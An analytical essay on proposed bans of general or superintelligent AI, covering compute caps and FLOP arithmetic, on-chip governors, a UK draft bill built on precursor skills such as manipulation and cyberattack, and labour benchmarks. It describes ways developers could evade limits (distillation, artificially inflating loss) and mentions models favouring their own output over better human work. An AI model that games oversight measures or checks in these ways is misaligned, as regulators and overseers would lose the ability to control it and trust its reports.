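Nine days before it found the proof, Claude had read a construction that OpenAI published in October for an easier problem. Its proof kept the general approach but joined the blocks together differently. Reading and adapting a recent result takes wide knowledge of mathematics, but not obviously any knowledge of medicine or law. A model trained only on mathematics might therefore have found the proof, though none seems to have solved a problem of this standing. Specialised provers still matched general models in 2025, when Aristotle and general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Aristotle is not entirely narrow either, since it uses a language model to sketch its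 arguments.

Aguirre could reply that a general model that helps mathematicians is still a tool. That reasonably describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician with ties to Anthropic, used the company's Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Another mathematician, cited in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, warned that the disproof took more than a one-line prompt. People also contributed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced the result as its own and later acknowledged the contribution of Spanish researchers, who said the method was theirs.

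The reply works less well for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate results along the way. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on such a proof since 2024 and expected it to take years. A system that does expert work across many subjects and can work for 11 days with little supervision has all three properties that Aguirre does not want combined. Under his scheme, the developer would have needed approval before training it.

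### Why training on other subjects can help

General models get some of their best specialist skills from training that was not aimed at those skills. Anthropic has said it did not explicitly train its Mythos Preview model to find and exploit security flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a narrow skill ever requires broad training. Tegmark campaigned for the ban on superintelligence as president of the Future of Life Institute, so he had no obvious interest in finding that narrow AI is hard to build. The researchers gave small neural networks strings of 64 ones and zeros, each containing four hidden groups of four digits. In the easy version of the task, the network had to work out whether one group contained an odd or even number of ones.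 In the hard version, it had to do the same for all 16 digits in the four groups combined. Extra digits showed which groups counted, but the network had to learn from examples where the groups were.

The hard version is difficult because a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than a coin toss, so it gets little indication that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

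Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, and 27 learned the hard version within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on hard puzzles alone learned it. The researchers suggest that the successful networks first learned to solve each group of four digits and then combined the four answers, so they never had to handle all 16 digits at once.

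This is good evidence that training on a single task can fail where broader training works. It is weaker evidence that a medical model needs to know about Roman history, because the additional training was on parts of the same puzzle. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train many narrow systems on data from one field. They give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need a large body of text. Aguirre is less sure about that example, because he thinks a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for the road.

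Developers usually adapt a general model rather than train a new one for each field, so Michaud and colleagues also compared these two approaches. They cut parts out of a small general language model, Llama 3.2 1B, and retrained the rest on Python code. The result predicted Python code better than a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same amount of data. Cutting parts at random worked about as well in the end as cutting the parts that seemed least relevant, which suggests that the model's knowledge of Python was not stored in a separate part.

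Banning all general models would also remove the starting point for many narrow ones, but a law that banned only the strongest would leave developers with plenty to work from. Aguirre expects that a developer with limited computing power might spend half of it on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks, to get expert performance on those tasks along with near-human general ability. Nobody has shown how much of the best 2026 models' performance a model trained this way would keep.

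### The dangers of narrow systems

A model that is useful in only one field can still do great harm. A system that designs proteins for medicines may also be able to design toxic ones, because both tasks draw on much of the same knowledge. For this reason, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Evo 2, like the virology model that Aguirre would move to a higher tier, could be allowed under a test for generality or autonomy, and a rule about jobs would probably not cover it either.

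Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law, and Aguirre worries that a capable and obedient AI system would remove that obstacle. He proposes controlling access to powerful tools and restricting which ones developers may publish. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to check. That is probably true of a model for reading mammograms, but being narrow does not make a model safe if the one thing it specialises in is dangerous.

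Narrow systems can also fail in ways that surprise the people who rely on them. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He used a tactic that a human opponent would have noticed. Researchers had discovered it by training another program to look for weaknesses. A similar weakness in a system that controls a power grid could be disastrous.

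### What a ban would cost

How much people would lose depends on which systems the law covers. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence would still allow AlphaFold and the breast-screening software, and arguably the general models of 2026, depending on the definition. Chopra's rule would keep a model like Claude off the market but let Anthropic use one internally, so it would not have prevented the result on invariant subspaces. But outside programmers could not have used the model to verify their own software.

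The greatest potential loss is in medicine. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". For a rough comparison with the danger of extinction, suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of the about 60 million deaths each year and that a ban delayed it by ten years. Then 300 million people would die because of the delay, or nearly 4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 4 percentage points.

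If narrow tools could prevent half of those 300 million deaths anyway, a ban would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 2 percentage points to be justified. The better the tools are, the smaller the reduction needed. Supporters of a ban can also count the future generations who would never be born after an extinction, and many of them consider this decisive. But the calculation assumes that the ban works. If another country built the same system anyway, people would suffer the harm from the delay and still face the danger.

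The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion in a 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people now alive. Because they will all eventually die anyway, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting if success would give people far longer and better lives. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Aguirre would keep the pause in place until developers could guarantee safety, however long that took.

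Supporters of a ban meant to protect jobs could not justify delaying a cure by pointing to the risk of extinction. They would have to argue that keeping people in work was worth the wait, which would be a hard case to make to someone with motor neurone disease. Most supporters would probably prefer to exempt medical research.

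## Limits on computing power

Computing power is usually the first filter, partly because few medical systems take enormous amounts of it to train. A ban covering only systems that do would hardly need an exemption for medical research. Developers can also calculate the computing power in advance, since they choose a model's size and book the chips before training starts. A regulator could therefore stop a run before the system exists, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until after training.

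The chips also come from very few suppliers. Aguirre points out that ASML makes all the machines that etch advanced AI chips, that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and that only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Google, build the hardware around them. Unlike software, a building full of chips can't be copied for almost nothing and sent across a border. Aguirre and the European and American legislators who have written numerical limits chose their numbers to keep AI safe and under control, not to protect jobs.

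### Counting the operations

Language models process text in word-pieces, usually called tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Engineers estimate the training compute of such a model from the amount of text and the number of parameters, another name for its weights:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces of training data

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece in the training data. Predicting the word-piece takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

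Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion word-pieces of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above a limit of 10²⁵. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. Meta released two Llama models of about these sizes in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the larger one took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

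Specialised scientific models usually need much less compute. AlphaFold took around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and one fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁵ limit. The DNA model Evo 2 comes closer to the limit. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI searched in 2025 for biology, audio and game-playing models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none.

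Narrow AI models can also take large amounts of computing power to train. Epoch AI's survey of large models found that the first to pass 10²³ FLOP were two versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Epoch AI also thinks that three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute reflects how much a developer was willing to spend, and in recent years developers have spent the most on general models.

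Outsiders cannot reliably determine how much computing power was used to train a model. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that might have been. It had enough information to make a precise estimate for only nine of the 33. It estimated many of the others from their scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For a Llama model that actually took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵, which wrongly placed it above the 10²⁵ limit. A law based on compute would have to require developers to report their own figures.

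### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would cap the total compute used to produce any model output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit any model above either limit until they agreed internationally to lift the cap. Developers would have to report models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He equates the lower speed with about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about 100 of the B200 chips that were new in early 2025, at a cost of about $5 million. Hardware running at either speed would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to reach the corresponding total.

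The speed cap exists because people cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times the chief executive's speed. But the cap would protect few jobs. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter to write a word-piece, so a copy writing 100 word-pieces a second, faster than anyone can read, uses 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Hardware running at the cap could support more than a million such copies. Aguirre says that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low.

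He also proposes an unusually broad way of counting compute. Developers would include every computation that could have changed the model's output: preparing the data, training, later fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI system wrote some of the training data, the compute used to train that system would count too, and so on back until a person had made a significant change to the material. At first developers would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually each output would carry a cryptographic record of the compute behind it.

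Aguirre's rules don't count discarded trial models, so a company could run thousands of experiments and count only the model it kept. This is convenient for developers, but they also use those trials to discover better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says companies are using a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work best.

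To enforce the caps, he would build controls into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use the signed messages to check the chip's location. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. The manufacturer could also give each chip a list of the chips it may connect to. That would limit the size of a cluster and so restrict the training of large models, which requires very fast connections between many chips.

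A governor could also license a fixed amount of computation at a time, so that a model would stop when the licence ran out. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission to keep running. The governor would see usage figures but not the data or the model. Apple already uses similar security features to lock stolen phones remotely.

Aguirre thinks software updates could add many of these controls to existing chips, though a robust version would need new hardware. Chip owners would have an obvious reason to refuse the update. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Smuggling on that scale makes location checks look useful, but it also shows how hard buyers will work to avoid controls. An American rule would cover most of the hardware even before any international system of checks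 existed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He also admits that, within one country, his scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation. Someone who supports a ban because a few institutions might become too powerful could reasonably object to giving a government or a chip company this much control.

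### The same number in two laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. Developers can keep training while they take these steps.

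The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a much harsher restriction at the same threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had a full staff and clear rules. Developers would then need the department's permission. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause would cover systems on the scale of GPT-4, which was more than three years old when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

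| Rule | Limit | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties to test, report and reduce risks |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Developer reports its compute |
| US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer reports the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Work pauses |
| Aguirre's caps | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Prohibition |

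A developer whose model would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train could use a tenth less training text and stay below either law's threshold, with little loss of quality. The European Commission could still designate the model. The American sponsors would need a similar power, or a lower limit, to cover such a model.

### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

The number of models above any fixed limit grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The range for 2027 was about 10 to 80, but even at the low end, there would be many more models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or raise the limit over time.

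Better training methods are a reason to lower a cap on computing power over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast developers are reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. The compute needed halves every six to eight months. If it fell threefold a year, a middling rate, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14 months. Aguirre's cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four years to keep out the same abilities. Aguirre foresaw this problem and proposed that an international agency adjust the cap.

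Raising the limit on computing power to keep a regulator's workload manageable would let through abilities that the old limit had kept out. If the regulator lowered the limit instead, it would soon be inspecting models that university laboratories could afford to train.

A cap might slow this leakage somewhat. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many improvements work like this, developers below a cap would gain less from them than the historical figures suggest. But 10²⁵ FLOP is already a large run, so these developers would probably still gain a good deal.

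Companies can also improve a model by using more compute after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and that computation does not count towards a limit on training. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of the measures it examined at about the time these models appeared. Developers had also begun to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the rule of thumb leaves it out.

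Aguirre's limit on total compute includes the computation a model uses to answer, so it handles reasoning models better than either law does. His speed cap is less reliable, because engineers can get more out of the same number of operations. Bogaart and colleagues report that AI hardware's performance in running models can improve much more than its FLOP per second does.

Developers can also get around a limit through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters learns from two trillion word-pieces that the 400-billion-parameter model wrote. Training the small model takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below 10²⁵. Aguirre would add the large model's 3.6 × 10²⁵, which would put the small one over his reporting threshold. This rule is sensible where one company owns both models, but a developer who collected the text from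 a rival's chatbot would not know the rival's figure, and one who collected it from the web might not know that a model had written it.

### The jump in OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that bear on how quickly a limit on computing power could go out of date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

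The multiple depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. It also reports that the acceleration in Anthropic's loss is less clear, and that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching jump. The data therefore establish that OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly, but are much weaker evidence that its finished products did.

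More compute and better methods both lower the loss, but a compute limit directly restrains only compute, so it matters why the loss fell. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI solving problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research in much larger runs. If that is right, a cap could have prevented part of the jump. But a regulator watching only the FLOP count would have missed the jump if most of it came from new methods.

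Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss itself, which would account for better training methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's contribution to the discussion, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, because the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

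Companies could also cheat by artificially raising a capable model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The paper still favours a limit on loss as one measure among several.

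Larsen and colleagues warn that almost any way of slowing AI lets unused resources build up, which under a compute cap would be chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If chip production continued under a cap and a government lifted the cap after three years, or a company broke it, developers could combine the extra chips with every improvement in method since the cap began. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the risk of a sudden jump, if everyone kept to it.

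### What the count leaves out

Critics of compute limits object that the number of operations used to train a system does not measure how dangerous it is or how it will affect employment. A biology model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could be much more dangerous than a video generator trained with more. Training compute is an imperfect guide even to ability. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

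Defenders reply that compute is only used to select systems for closer inspection. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and would use other tests as well. This is a good defence of Aguirre's reporting requirement and of the European rule, under which a developer can show that its model is harmless. It is weaker for the American pause and Aguirre's caps, because whether work may continue under them depends on the compute count alone. Defending those measures requires the stronger argument that stopping dangerous systems justifies stopping some harmless ones.

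Using a limit on computing power to select models for inspection does not help a legislator who wants to protect jobs. Inspectors can clear a harmless model that was selected by mistake, but they would never see the software in a driverless lorry, because it would be far below the limit.

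## Thresholds based on what a system can do

A developer can stay below a limit on computing power and still build a system with dangerous abilities, so some legislators would rather restrict the abilities themselves. The fullest attempt is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons in September 2026. It has little chance of becoming law, since *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that private members' bills very rarely do, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are instead looking at narrower measures against national security risks. But ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so the bill's clauses may reappear elsewhere.

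Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches the full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that it uses "capability" instead of "capabilities". Section numbers here refer to the full draft.

### A definition based on power over the state

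Section 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on the system's intelligence, generality or computing power, or on whether it obeys its owner. A narrow program that could shut down every police force's communications might meet it, while a system that far exceeded every living scientist would not unless it could also overcome the authorities.

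The draft never mentions jobs, and the closest it comes is the word "displace". If the Home Office replaced its visa caseworkers with software, the draft would cover that software only if it could also seriously damage national security. Sobel argues for the bill on grounds of security and loss of control in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He had earlier described superintelligence as AI that outcompetes people at economically valuable tasks, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That definition would have covered far more labour-replacing systems than the draft's does.

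Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so the bill relies on precursor capabilities, as Hernández recommended. Most of its practical effect would come from them.

### The precursors

The draft names only compute as a "precursor resource" and sets no limit in FLOP. The Home Secretary would choose large suppliers of AI chips or cloud computing, who would have to record their customers, how much computing power each received and, if they knew, what it was for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it.

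It also names four "precursor skills". The last column below suggests labour-replacing systems that might have them.

| Skill | What the system can do with little human direction | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Break into computer systems | An agent that does a security tester's job |
| Manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions likely to cause serious harm | An exceptionally persuasive sales agent |
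| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money, credit or revenue to pay for services or staff | An agent that runs an online shop |
| Developing dangerous technology | Design, make or procure weapons and other technology that seriously endangers the public | An agent that does a weapons engineer's job |

Of the four skills, acquiring money covers the most ordinary work. An agent would have this skill if it could find freelance jobs, do them, collect the fees and spend them on more computing power, whether the jobs were bookkeeping or advertising copy. If an agent kept the books for one employer and never controlled any money, whether it had the skill would depend on what else its underlying model could do. The clause on dangerous technology lists vehicles that can cause physical harm, so an agent that designed cars by itself might qualify, but a driverless lorry would not because it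 only drives. Most translation systems, X-ray readers and automatic receptionists would have none of the four skills.

A system has a skill only if it can exercise that skill "independently", and section 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". For these skills, having a bank employee click "approve" every 13 seconds therefore does not stop a system from counting as independent.

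The draft bill's third kind of precursor is an "accelerant", a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The only one it names is automated AI research and development, which covers AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of choosing experiments, designing and training models, or designing and making AI hardware, without a person specifying or approving the plan before each important stage. AI researchers and AI chip designers are therefore the only workers whose replacement the bill comes close to prohibiting outright, and it does so because automating their work could lead to superintelligence, not to protect their jobs.

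According to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, companies are already using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. The prime minister quotes the letter in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In Britain, the legality of such work would depend on how often a person approved it.

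### Offences, penalties and exemptions

Section 7 would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing superintelligence or making its development easier, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Work on an accelerant, or work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, would count as making development easier. Someone accused of the intentional offence could not argue in defence that the work had beneficial aims, followed a voluntary safety code or was incidental to other research.

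To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that there was a substantial risk, and that the accused either gave it too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do, so the test depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

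An individual could receive a life sentence for either offence, for deploying or operating a superintelligent system, or for working on an accelerant. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a continuing offence, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. It would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. Hernández worried that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business, but these penalties would make that difficult.

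The Home Secretary would also have to make rules to stop developers from improving the precursor skills by accident. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training and watch for other abilities that might carry over to the precursor skills. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk that its work would materially improve a skill, so a company that made software for hearing aids would presumably have little to do. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the rules went no further than necessary.

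This proportionality requirement is the closest the draft comes to exempting narrow tools. The draft has no exemption for medicine, research or single-purpose systems, although ControlAI's campaign statement, quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, praises the benefits of specialised AI. The requirement also applies only to the precautions, so it would not help anyone accused of working on an accelerant. The state is not exempt either, because the offences bind the Crown. On a plain reading, they would cover an intelligence agency building a better hacking agent.

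### A chip designer and a coding assistant

Suppose that a company in Cambridge sells a program that designs chips for training AI. An engineer enters the required speed and power consumption, and the program chooses and tests a layout overnight, with little approval from anyone. The program is narrow by almost any definition, since it cannot even write a letter. It would still be unlawful, because section 6 of the draft lists the design of specialised AI hardware as automated research, and the program makes important design decisions that no person has approved. The draft has no exception that would cover the company if the chips were for a cancer laboratory.

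The company could probably make the program lawful by having an engineer approve the plan before each important stage. The draft does not specify how carefully the engineer must review the plan. The rule that disregards nominal human involvement applies only to precursor skills, so an engineer who approved layouts without looking at them might satisfy section 6. The same program could design chips for washing machines without any approval, because the clause covers only hardware intended mainly for AI.

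Suppose a company in London trains a new version of its coding assistant and finds that it can break into computer systems by itself, which the old version could not do. If the company trained the assistant to attack systems, it probably committed the intentional offence, even if it meant to help customers find and fix their own weaknesses. If the company only wanted the assistant to write better code, the new ability was an accident, as Anthropic says it was with Mythos Preview.

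In that case the court would presume a substantial risk, but the company would probably have acted lawfully if it had followed the official precautions, tested for the skill and stopped on finding it. Breaking the rules on precautions would establish recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. The company would have a much weaker case if it trained the next version in the same way, because it would know what to expect. The Home Secretary could also order it to stop for six months at a time, whether or not it had broken the law.

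Such improvements are common. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). That rate is more than fivefold a year, so almost any leading coding model trained in Britain would show a material improvement. To be safe from prosecution, its developer would have to make it better at writing programs without making it better at breaking them, which may be impossible because both require understanding how programs fail.

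The developer could avoid the difficulty by moving abroad, since the bill does not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. A British employer would not commit an offence merely by using a foreign model that had a precursor skill, so it could still replace its programmers with an American coding agent.

### Measuring the replacement of labour

A bill to protect jobs would need a way to measure how much paid work a system can do. Researchers have built several tests of this, but none were designed for use in court.

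GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 48%, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

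The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Freelancers had already done the projects for money, taking an average of 29 hours each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects.

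METR takes a different approach and measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *β* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 0.7, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. METR found a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In February 2026 it estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

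Epoch AI's test is the closest to what an employer would do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that would have to check its own work.

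A legislator could turn each of these tests into a threshold. The figures in the second column are only illustrations.

| Test | Threshold for a ban | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins or ties half of the comparisons | GPT-5.4 is well above it |
| Remote Labor Index | Completes a quarter of the projects | Manus was far below it |
| METR's time horizon | Half of eight-hour tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 is probably above it |
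| Epoch AI's tasks | Meets the employee standard on one task | None of the six models reaches it |

The choice of test would matter more than the score set as the threshold. In the autumn of 2025, GDPval put the best model close to parity with professionals, while the Remote Labor Index found that the best agent could complete almost none of the freelancers' projects. Both results can be right, because most GDPval tasks are single, clearly specified pieces of work, which is the part of a job that AI does best. Neither test covers meetings, unclear instructions or clients who change their requests at short notice.

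General benchmarks are an even less reliable guide to employment. Epoch AI also combines many standard tests into one index. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on that index, although they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. The previous versions were close on both measures. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

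A narrow system could replace an entire occupation and still score close to zero on all four tests. A translation program would fail nearly every task in GDPval, and a driverless lorry could not attempt any of them. To catch such systems, a law would need a threshold for each occupation, which would require many more tasks than the 30 per occupation in GDPval. If a model won or tied half of those 30, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, too wide to settle a dispute about a licence. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also too imprecise, because its confidence interval includes horizons of less than eight hours.

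Researchers also disagree about which work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by their share of GDP, because AI affects some fields much more than others. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, and it would suit a regulator enforcing Sobel's bill. But GDPval's method is better for a legislator worried about employment, who also has to consider estate agents and council clerks.

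### The limits of testing

Because tests usually come after training, thieves might copy a dangerous model, or its developer might use it internally, before anyone has finished testing it. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to keep AI under control. Developers can reduce the risk by testing unfinished versions during training. The draft bill also lets the Home Secretary intervene when a skill is "approaching" a dangerous level. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal use among the gaps in British regulation. Late testing matters less if the aim is to protect jobs, since a model that nobody outside the company can use has replaced few people.

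Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when it has one attempt and no tools, but succeed when it can run programs and check its answers. In a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and three colleagues compared techniques for improving models after training. Most raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A regulator might therefore clear a model that a customer could push over the threshold two months later.

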